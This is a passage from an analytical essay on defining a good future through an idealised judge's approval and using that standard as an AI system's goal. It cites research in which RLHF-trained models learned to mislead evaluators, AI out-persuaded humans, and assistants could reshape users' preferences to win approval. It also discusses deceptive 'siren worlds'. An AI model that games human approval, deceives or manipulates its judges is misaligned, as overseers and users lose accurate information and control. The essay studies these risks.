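| 10⁹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | Almost certainly neither |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 10 billion | 10⁻¹⁰ | Almost certainly an acceptable world |
| 10¹³⁰ | 10³⁰ | 10 billion | Almost certainly a deceptive world |

Acceptable worlds outnumber deceptive ones by 10²⁰ to one in every row, but this doesn't help in the last row. Armstrong suggests stopping the search after 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² worlds. The designer can then expect ten or a hundred acceptable worlds, with a negligible chance of a deceptive one.

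Nobody knows the real frequencies, and a safe range exists only if deceptive worlds are much rarer than acceptable ones. One commenter doubts that they are, because a future run by an AI with almost the right goals might look like a siren or marketing world, and there are probably more ways to get an AI's goals almost right than exactly right. If one world in 10⁹⁵ were like that, a search large enough to find one acceptable world would also find about 100,000 of them. Armstrong called this an interesting thought and didn't dispute it.

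Paul Christiano, whose proposal for indirect normativity partly inspired the post, asks why the search should be so much more powerful than the evaluation. A judge as capable as whatever found the siren world would be much harder to fool. Armstrong answers that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, while a judge that good would require us to have already solved most of the problem of specifying values. This seems right for anything people might build. But Christiano points out that if the whole process is hypothetical and serves as a definition of "good", neither the search nor the judge presupposes an AI. A philosopher can then make the judge as powerful as she likes, but ordinary people may have no reason to trust its verdicts, which is the same problem that galaxy Joe raises.

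### What a full description rules out

If learning about the hidden suffering in a siren world would change the judge's verdict, a description that omits it isn't full. So by definition, hiding its evils can't help a siren world pass a test that requires a full description.

This is less reassuring in practice, because somebody has to find what a superintelligent designer has hidden, and a judge who reads one page in 7.3 million can't do it alone. One commenter suggests requiring the AI to present its design in an open format, so that other people and AIs can check whether the inhabitants are really free. That would help expose the puppets, provided the checkers were capable and wanted to find them.

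A full description doesn't rule out a marketing world that has nothing to hide. Another commenter imagines people who believe, correctly, that their existence depends on looking attractive to whoever is choosing between futures. Nobody lies to them or threatens them. They arrange their whole society for show, perhaps with many flashing lights. A judge could read all of this, including the reason for the lights, and still like this future best. On the constitutive use, the future is then good unless the conditions C forbid that kind of appeal. Her approval is only weak evidence on the evidential use, because the people arranged their society that way just to get it.

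A longer description can even make things worse, because it includes whatever people in that future write. In a further comment, an inspector looks at a picture of a random place on Earth in a predicted future. She sees a billboard with a very persuasive argument for building a dangerous machine, along with instructions. She builds it, and the decision she was supposed to make no longer matters.

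Leaving the billboard out of the description would protect the judge, but the definition requires including it if reading it would change her verdict. The definition doesn't distinguish between facts that inform her and facts that influence her in some other way. A designer could add that distinction to C, but would then have to separate insight from mind-hacking, which is difficult even when the influence is only a novel.

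### Apples and bananas

Several commenters agree that the best-looking future probably isn't the best one but deny that a less thorough search would do better. If A(w) is how good a future w really is and B(w) is how good it looks to the judge, A and B peak at different futures, but A could still be high where B is highest. If B is the designer's best estimate of A, the future at the peak of B is still her best bet. Lowering the bar doesn't in itself make people freer or kinder, because it lets in some futures that are better in ways she didn't measure and others that are worse in those ways.

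Armstrong replies that reaching the peak of B will probably use up effort that could have gone into A. In his example, A counts apples and B counts bananas, and a world that has put everything into bananas will probably have no apples. The same thing can happen when each future divides a fixed amount of effort between being good and looking good:

| Future | Effort on being good | Effort on looking good |
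| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | 10 | 10 |
| Middling | 30 | 30 |
| Rich | 50 | 50 |
| Rich, with everything spent on looks | 0 | 100 |

Among the first three futures, appearance is a perfect guide to quality. A search for the best-looking future ignores them and picks the fourth.

One commenter objects that the things people value are more closely connected than apples and bananas. An engineer who asks for a fast, efficient and durable car will get an aerodynamic one without mentioning aerodynamics. Similarly, a society that is free, educated and fair would probably have little crime, even if nobody asked for that. Another reader replies that the car needn't be aerodynamic if you remove the air. The weakness in the objection is that good things come together because of how the world normally works, and a sufficiently powerful optimiser can change how it works.

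The objectors seem right that a thorough search isn't harmful in itself. Armstrong's argument also needs a trade-off between appearance and quality among the top candidates, and that trade-off could be mild. Another commenter shares his intuition but thinks the best-looking future might still be very good. This commenter also gives a reason to expect the trade-off to get worse as the search continues. A world gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while human biases stay about as easy to exploit.

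The size of the trade-off is partly an empirical question. One commenter proposes telling the AI only half of what people want and counting how often its choices satisfy the other half. Researchers could start with a small case, such as plans for a town, and repeat the test with increasingly thorough searches. If the AI's choices usually satisfied the withheld half too, the commenter with the car would have a good case. If they did so only in the less thorough searches, that would support Armstrong.

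### Smaller searches and what they cost

Armstrong's remedy is to search less hard. The designer could go through futures in random order and take the first acceptable one, an idea he credits to a commenter called Lumifer. On his figures, the chance that this future is deceptive is about 1 in 10²⁰, however many worlds remain unsearched. Choosing at random from a complete list of acceptable futures gives the same odds, but the designer has to compile the list first.

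Both methods give her a typical acceptable future rather than one of the best. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that a merely pleasant future may be worth a tiny fraction of the best one, that is an enormous loss. If "good" only has to mean much better than today, the loss may be worth accepting.

Neither method makes the judge more accurate. Random choice only stops the search from favoring futures that look best, so in the screening example, the first future she accepts still has a 68% chance of being bad. The designer could raise the pass mark, which would probably reduce ordinary mistakes, but raising it far enough brings the original problem back. In the search of 10 million futures, only the ten impostors would reach a pass mark of 96.

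The candidates also have to come from a source that isn't trying to win approval. Armstrong concedes that when an evil AI supplies them, taking the first acceptable one is as dangerous as taking the best, and probably more so. The first one the AI offers could be a siren world.

He also suggests considering only the futures that a few real decisions could lead to. With 25 yes-or-no decisions, there are 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 combinations, so few that a deceptive future is very unlikely to be among them by chance. An acceptable future would be almost as unlikely if the combinations led to random futures, but it is more likely here because they all start from the present world and differ in ways that people believe are important. Another reader adds that people act to bring about what they value, so the futures they are likely to produce already reflect many values that no inspector would think to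 check.

Even 33.5 million futures are too many for human judges. If a judge needed a year to read about each one, a panel of a thousand would need more than 33,000 years. Ten decisions would give 1,024 futures, which the same panel could finish in just over a year. But the designer then excludes any future that those ten decisions can't reach, and she has to predict where each combination of decisions leads.

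This method also fails if one of the decisions creates something that has a reason to seek the judge's approval. In a commenter's example, one decision is whether to buy shares in a small AI company. If people buy them, the company later builds an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. That AI will exist only if the judge approves of a future in which people bought the shares, so it has a reason to make that future irresistible to her. Armstrong says it is crucial that none of the decisions produce such an AI. This condition is demanding because, in his own example, the decisions are which of 25 very different AIs to switch on.

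### Training on human ratings

Developers of language models already optimise for human approval on a smaller scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model then learns to give answers with high predicted ratings.

Some of the resulting failures are easy to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) mentions a model trained on predicted upvotes from a question-and-answer website, which learned to write longer answers of lower quality. A human reader can reject an answer like that. The paper investigates whether training also produces wrong answers that people accept.

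They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Human evaluators judged work the models produced before and after this training. The evaluators had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of several thousand words, or ten minutes to test a program. A false positive here is a wrong answer that an evaluator called correct.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Rise in human approval | Change in false positives |
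| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Predicted ratings of arguments about such passages | 6.0 points | From 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | From 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | Up 18.3 points |

People approved of the answers more often, but the answers barely became more accurate. According to Wen and colleagues, the question-answering model learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers, and the programming model learned to write code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. An evaluator with three minutes, like a judge with a summary, doesn't have time to read the whole record.

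These results would be good evidence that Goodhart's law applies to human approval, but they may be wrong. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. In the full critique, they acknowledge that their own evidence is partial, but they think the bugs alone are enough to threaten the conclusions. In a version on the forum LessWrong, they say the findings reveal little about how far standard training, which uses ratings from paid annotators, leads models to mislead people.

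A designer therefore can't use the table to estimate how often training on ratings produces outputs that seem right but aren't. A badly built reward may still illustrate Goodhart's law, but it doesn't show that human approval has the same flaw. The models were also far weaker than those of 2026. A stronger model might be better at misleading people, or might more often get high ratings by being right.

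### Persuading the judge

There is stronger evidence that a capable system can change people's opinions when it tries to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and humans persuaded nearly 7,000 online participants in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a human. The experts in the study competed with the AI as persuaders, so it doesn't show that an AI can persuade experts.

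| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 4.1 |

For a yes-or-no standard, the number of people who changed sides matters more. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

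The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

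These findings raise a concern about a standard that relies on full description. A judge who reads about a future for a year will meet far more than 37 claims and may find the sheer number persuasive. But the persuader in the experiments argued for one side, while a full description must also report whatever is wrong with the future. The risk of the judge being misled is greatest when the system that writes the description benefits from the judge's approval.

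The experiments show that approval can rise substantially even when the judge can't tell whether the reasons for it are true. They don't show that a search for approval would find this weakness by itself, because the researchers told the AI to persuade people and gave it a strategy. They also don't show that participants ended up with worse opinions, since some of the models were more accurate than the humans.

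When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A designer could therefore make the judge wait several months before her verdict counts. The wait should start after she has finished with the description, because the researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

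## Giving the standard to an AI system as its goal

The standard defines a good future by the verdict of a fully informed judge. An AI system with this goal has to act without ever receiving that verdict, because the mother won't spend 2.4 million years reading about the cure and galaxy Joe doesn't exist. The system has to predict what the judge would have said, so its behaviour depends on the prediction at least as much as on the definition.

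Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an article on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, defines the value of a world as how good its author would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. A powerful AI should then take the action with the highest expected value. With a yes-or-no verdict, this becomes

> score(a) = Σ P(w | a) × P(J would call w good)

where the sum covers every future w, and P(w | a) is the probability that w follows if the system takes action a.

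The system can misjudge both how likely a future is and how likely the mother is to approve of it. Suppose a trial with volunteers has an 80% chance of producing the cure and a 20% chance of failing. If she would approve of the future with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.2 after a failure, the trial scores (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.76. A trial on kidnapped people is certain to work. If the system wrongly believes there is an 80% chance that she would approve, that trial scores 0.8 and the system chooses it. As with siren worlds, a search through many plans tends to pick those whose chance of approval the system has overestimated.

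*Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) uses Nick Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in a letter in a sealed envelope. The goal stays fixed while the machine's beliefs about the letter change. The machine has little reason to harm people while it investigates, because doing so would probably violate the values in the letter. The standard gives a system a similar goal, except that nobody has written the letter. The system has to work out what the judge would write if she read a full description of the future, although she will never read one.

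Petersen warns of what he calls thinkful wishing, in which people adjust what they want to fit the world, rather than adjusting their beliefs to fit what they want, as in wishful thinking. For example, someone who can't reach the grapes decides they must be sour. A system that learns its goal from evidence could do something similar by favouring evidence for goals that are easy to satisfy. Petersen cites Everitt and Hutter, who showed in 2016 that one standard design would have an incentive to do this. They proposed a fix but worried that it might not work in general.

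### Four designs

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) bases the goal on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) bases it on what one person would write after thinking in ideal conditions. Russell proposes machines that stay uncertain about what people prefer and defer to them. In a simpler design, the system asks actual people to approve particular proposals.

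| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Russell | Approval of proposals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description | Whatever the system knows | Whatever she chooses to examine | None, since the system learns from behaviour | A summary of one plan |
| Judge | Living people, as they would become | One hypothetical person | Actual people | Actual people |
| Conditions | More knowledge, faster thought, growth together | Ample time and a powerful computer | Ordinary life | Minutes or months, as the designer allows |
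| What the system predicts | What they would want, and where they would agree | What she would finally write | Which futures people prefer | Which plans people would approve |
| If the prediction is wrong | It acts on the error unless it detects that the forecast is unreliable | It acts on the error | People can correct it while it remains uncertain | People reject the plan, or approve a bad one |

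### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky begins with an example in which Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred wants box B in the sense Yudkowsky calls "volition." This is easy to predict because Fred would be almost the same person if he knew where the diamond was.

It is much harder to say what Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, would want an AI system's code to look like. He would need years of education first, and different educations would lead him to different answers. But some of his current wishes already apply to what the system does. He wouldn't want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

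Coherent extrapolated volition applies this to everyone. The system should do what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The last condition is included because people don't develop their values in isolation. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to stop Steve from hurting others, but he actually hates Steve and also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If that belief would grow stronger over the years and Fred would come to be horrified by his plan, Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

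The system also has to estimate how far to trust its forecast. Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures:

- Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse a banana if you had one and complain if you didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now.

All three should weaken a "yes" more than a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our incomprehensibly distant future selves will value cheesecake greatly. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. His view fits the evidence that people's rejections are steadier than their approvals.

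If the forecast is too chaotic, a young system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. This protects people from errors that show up as uncertainty, but a forecast can also be precise and wrong. Yudkowsky jokes that a process could replace Fred with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves and still be called a "volition-extrapolating dynamic". The forecast from such a process might have very little spread.

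According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered his essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because it confused a starting procedure for an AI system with a description of a nice place to live. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* doesn't recommend the goal for anyone's first advanced AI. Phrases such as "know more" are hard to define without making value judgments, so a first system should carry out limited tasks.

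The later account also discusses what to do if people's extrapolated wishes conflict. If they conflict about pizza toppings, the system should leave pizza toppings alone. If the procedure finds no agreement even that people should survive, the designers have probably chosen a silly procedure and should think again. But if the designers need a dozen attempts to find a procedure that passes, it might pass only because its remaining flaws are hidden.

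Designers also have to decide whether to look at the result before the system acts on it. In an example on Arbital, the ancient Greeks build such a system. If they look at the result, they may override a good future because it has no glorious deaths in battle, but if they don't, a programming error may turn their world into paperclips. One suggestion is to show the result to a single person, who can answer only "proceed" or "stop". This would add a real yes-or-no verdict to a hypothetical one, but it would expose that person to anything in the result that was dangerous to read.

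### A person with unlimited time to think

The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines the term as specifying an AI system's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value in ideal conditions. Christiano tried to make this mathematically precise. He proposed defining a particular person, placing her in a hypothetical setting with ample time and a powerful computer, and letting her write a rule for scoring futures. The system's goal is to get a high score under the rule she would write.

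The result of this process is definite even if nobody runs it, just as a distant digit of π has a definite value before anyone computes it. The system only needs beliefs about the result. Some are easy to form, since hardly any rule that a decent person would write gives a high score to a dead planet. Forming others is as hard as answering the questions that person would spend her time on.

This design avoids the reading problem, because she can build whatever tools she needs to examine a future. It also gives her enormous power, since her choice alone may decide what happens to everyone else. Yudkowsky instead starts from everyone alive. If the system misjudges what she would write, the definition doesn't require it to stop and ask a living person.

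Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that a system could pursue it without restrictions and not *obviously* cause a disaster. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. One danger is that the hypothetical person might consider how the machine that will act on her answer is likely to behave. This could influence what she writes, and the machine might favour behaviour that led her to write an easy goal. The danger is smaller if she ignores the machine, but she may need to think about it to choose a safe rule.

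### Machines that stay uncertain

The machines Russell proposes have one objective, to realise people's preferences. They start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour, and this uncertainty gives them a reason to defer to people.

Suppose a machine estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth +10 to the mother and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The machine can carry out the plan, ask her first, or switch itself off.

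| Choice | Expected value if she always answers correctly | Expected value if she is wrong one time in five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go ahead | 2 | 2 |
| Ask her first | 6 | 4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

Asking the person is better as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time, because she can block the plan when it would hurt her. If the machine were 99% sure the plan was good, asking would be worthwhile only if she was wrong less than 1% of the time. So the protection is weakest when people most need it, which is when the machine is confident and mistaken.

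The machine can become confidently mistaken because behaviour is ambiguous. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* points out that many sets of preferences would make the same behaviour optimal. If the mother doesn't ask about the captives, she may not mind, or it may never have occurred to her that there might be any.

### Approval of particular proposals

In the most modest design, the system shows people a plan and does nothing until they approve it. A designer can make sure these judges are rested and have time and second opinions, but they are still ordinary people reading a summary. If they dislike a plan, they reject it, and the system's mistake does very little harm.

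Prediction still matters, because the system chooses what to propose and how to describe it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is similar, since people judge what a model has already written. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that without special measures, such training may lead a language model to win over its raters by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The evidence on approval-seeking makes this worry credible, though it doesn't show how common the problem is.

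Approval also takes time. A system that makes thousands of decisions a second can't wait for a panel to discuss each one. People could approve general policies instead, but the system would then have to predict how they would want those policies applied to cases they never considered.

### Before, during or after

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob would hate this at first and would score each showing as −100. But the first showing turns him into a believer, who would score each one as +100. Suppose that the assistant has this choice for ten days, and that Bob scores every day as 0 if he never sees the material.

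| Whose verdict counts | Show it every day | Never show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's before it starts | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's on each day | 800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's, if the assistant had never influenced him | −1,000 | 0 |

If Bob scores an assistant at the end, it can get full marks by changing him until he is sincerely satisfied. It then doesn't need to deceive him when he gives the score. A system that people judge after the future arrives could change everyone in the same way, and the contented people who lie on the ground would give it an excellent score.

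Later verdicts have an advantage, though, because people often learn what something is like only by living with it. A designer who counts only the verdict given beforehand ignores that knowledge. If Bob is already a believer when the assistant learns his preferences, the assistant will try to keep him one, and to bring him back if he later changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

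Acting on a person's earlier verdict can also make them miserable later. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would come to hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

A third choice is to ask people whom the system has not influenced. They can change their minds for their own reasons, and the system gains nothing by manipulating anyone else. But they have no experience of the future they judge, so a good but strange one may shock them. They could also make serious mistakes without the system's influence. Arbital points out that if an AI did nothing for a thousand years, humanity might accidentally bliss itself out while trying to modify its own brains. The system also has to predict how people would have developed if nobody had built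 it, which becomes harder with every year that it shapes the world.

Shielding works best for verdicts that people give soon and on futures they can understand. Someone in 2026 can reject a plan to rewire her neighbours without living through it, but her verdict on daily life in 3026 is much less reliable.

### Eight ways to choose a self

Carroll and colleagues model the problem mathematically by replacing the usual fixed reward function with one, R_θ, that depends on a person's state of mind θ. The system's actions can change θ. If no way of acting is best by the standards of every θ the person could reach, somebody has to decide which θ counts.

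The numbers aren't enough to decide this. If the assistant offered piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, the same table could describe a boy who hates the first lesson and loves the rest, and many people would be glad that somebody had persisted.

The paper compares eight objectives. Four of them correspond to the rows of Bob's table. The others are:

- to maximise each moment's approval, but only in ways that leave people's development as it would have been
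- to look only one step ahead, so that the system can't plan to change anyone
- to choose one privileged set of values, which is where the paper places coherent extrapolated volition
- to act only in ways that every possible self would find at least as good as inaction

Looking only one step ahead is unsafe, as clickbait shows. A user likes the headline today but trusts the site less tomorrow, and a system that ignores the later effect keeps serving clickbait. Planning further ahead lets the system account for the lost trust, but it also gives manipulation more time to raise the user's approval. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple case in which a person has two possible states of mind and the change is permanent. A system that maximizes the sum of the person's approval at each step will change them if it plans far enough ahead and their average score would be higher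 in the long run after the change.

The last objective requires a kind of unanimity among selves. Write π for a way of acting, π₀ for doing nothing, and EU_θ for expected value by the standards of θ. The system may follow π only if

> EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

Among the options that pass, it picks one that it can't improve for any self without making another self worse off. This permits helpful influence, such as teaching that both the pupil and the expert they become would welcome. But in Bob's case, doing nothing is the only option that passes, because the original Bob rejects every showing.

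Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious, so there may be no straightforward solution. Their toy examples show only that each objective can fail, not how often it would. They also assume that the system knows exactly what every self would want. This strengthens the result in one way, because better prediction wouldn't remove the difficulty. They still have some hope, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

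Later work looks for rules about which changes should count. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which a system should follow, from changes it might ignore. A designer can give recent answers more weight if the change reflects better-formed preferences, or use methods that tolerate noise if the change is only noise. When the mother kept changing her mind about the paid volunteers, a system would have to know why, which it couldn't learn from her answers alone.

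*Constructive Alignment* proposes a limit on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. Let Δₜ be the distance at time t between the preferences she is expected to have with the system and those she would have under a chosen baseline. The total must stay within a budget B, and no single step may exceed a maximum δ:

> Δ₁ + Δ₂ + ... + Δₙ ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ for every t

This limit would slow down a system that was making people enthusiastic about lying on the ground, but it would also slow down an excellent teacher, because it restricts large changes whether or not they are improvements. The paper partly allows for this by letting the baseline vary, so an educational system might be compared with a human tutor.

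Too little change is also a risk. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system closely aligned with people's past preferences will suit those people less and less as they and their society change. A designer who permanently ties the system to people's verdicts from 2026 avoids manipulation, but by 2060 the system may be acting on verdicts that people no longer share.

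### How much philosophy to settle first

A designer has to decide what goal to give an AI system without knowing how capable or well aligned it will be. This is sometimes called the value definition problem. A good answer makes alignment easier, doesn't require magical abilities from the system, and leads to a good outcome if the system achieves it. "Be nice" fails because someone would still have to do all the work of explaining niceness to the machine.

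Bostrom favours leaving as much as possible to the system because he thinks a superintelligence would probably have more accurate beliefs than its designers. Armstrong replies that people must first say what human values are. In ordinary life, a person's choices, stated opinions and later regrets give roughly the same picture of her values, but they may conflict in extreme situations. A successful AI would put people in such situations, for example by ending poverty, and it would need a way to decide which of the three to trust.

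A third view is that designers can postpone most of the philosophy by building systems that do what their operators intend, using them to make the world safe and rich, and letting people work out their values afterwards. This requires much less of the first system. But the people who control it would still influence who gets to reflect and under what conditions, so the designers would already have made some of the choice about values.

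Arbital argues for giving an AI system a procedure rather than a list, using the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither wants a system that assumes the other's figure, but both can accept one that finds the mass by experiment. The comparison works if both sides agree on what counts as an experiment. In ethics, people may not agree on the procedure, because the choice of judge and conditions can decide the answer.

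The technical and philosophical work may also be hard to separate. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load any values they like later. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward, suits moral theories that also maximise something. It is less clear how to make such a system respect rights or settle for an outcome that is good enough. A yes-or-no standard requires only a good enough outcome, so engineers may have to choose methods with that in mind.

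Yudkowsky warned in 2004 that arguing about what goal to give an AI is easy, fun and distracting. He thought choosing one was only moderately difficult, and that it was much harder to build a system that would keep any goal its makers gave it without wiping out humanity. If he is right, even a perfect definition of a good future would not solve the harder problem.

### "Do what I would have wanted"

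A mathematical definition may not be necessary. In the forum post *Alignment*, Oleg Trott proposes telling a very good language model to do what a particular person would have wanted after thinking carefully for a while. The instruction refers to the person as she was before the superintelligence existed, so the system gains nothing by changing what she wants now. Trott expects a smarter system to interpret the instruction more accurately, and so to recognize that she didn't want everyone turned into paperclips.

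One commenter answers that a language model trained only to predict text produces whatever would probably follow the instruction on the internet, rather than carrying it out. If a page begins "Notes From a Prompt Factory", the likely continuation is fiction about a prompt factory. The model can give a sound proof that there are infinitely many primes, because the internet is full of them. If asked for the blueprints of a working fusion power plant, it would probably produce a fake, because nobody has published real ones, and a plan for a good future is more like those blueprints than like the proof.

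This objection is weaker against the systems people use in 2026, because developers train them further to follow instructions. But that training is open to another commenter's objection, that stating a goal is different from building a machine that faithfully pursues it, as Soares's example of contraceptives showed. The instruction works only if, at a minimum, the goal is the right one, the system pursues it, and the system predicts the person's wishes accurately.

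Capable models probably help most with the last of these. The second commenter thinks that modern language models already know a lot about human values, at least as encyclopedic fact. If so, a model could tell, without being given a definition of consent, that the mother would object to the kidnappings. It is much less clear that a model could predict her verdict on the mirrors that galaxy Joe loves, because no human writing shows what she would think after a thousand years of reflection.

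Other commenters disagree about whether there is any such verdict to predict. One has collected about a dozen objections to coherent extrapolated volition, many of them about how the order of arguments and experiences can change the views a person ends up with. Another accepts that there is no single best answer but would be happy with a random choice among the many worlds that people would love. A third suspects that extrapolation is fairly stable at first and becomes unstable only when taken to the limit. He would extrapolate only as far as a judge who is perhaps twice as intelligent, thinks for ten times as long, and has ten times as much information. That seems sensible, and it resembles the earlier advice to trust Joe's ghost further than galaxy Joe, but nobody has shown where extrapolation stops being stable.

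### Instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values

Gabriel compares six things that a system could aim at. The mother's request for a cure shows how they differ.

| Target | What the system does | A problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Finds a cure by any means, as she literally asked | It ignores everything she left out |
| Expressed intentions | Finds a cure without the harms she obviously meant to exclude | She may intend something harmful or mistaken |
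| Revealed preferences | Does what her past behaviour suggests she prefers | She has probably never faced such a choice |
| Informed preferences | Does what she would want if rational and informed | She might still want to harm someone |
| Interests | Does what is objectively best for her | Her interests may conflict with the captives' |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, by her or her society's standards | People disagree about those standards |

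The standard is closest to informed preferences, although it asks about a whole future and may use many judges. Gabriel raises several objections to relying on preferences. People have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. People who have had little may also learn to want little. A full description could show them that others live better, but they might still believe they deserve no more.

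Giving the system the goal of promoting people's interests avoids some of these problems. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about well-being than about what it is rational to want, since nearly everyone accepts that health, shelter and education matter. But something can be in a person's interest without being permissible. It might be in a whole society's interest to blame an innocent man to prevent a riot, and the goal of promoting interests alone would not rule this out.

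He therefore prefers values, in the form of principles that combine the other targets. One such principle would let people direct the system as they like unless doing so harms somebody else. He thinks designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs endorse on reflection, and that they don't have to identify the true morality to do so.

This applies reflective endorsement to principles instead of futures, so the judge doesn't need a description of the next thousand years. The mother and the widow, for example, can both endorse a rule against experimenting on people without their consent. A system that followed the rule would reject the kidnappings without having to predict how anyone would judge the future they lead to. It would still have to decide whether volunteers who were too poor to refuse the money had really consented.
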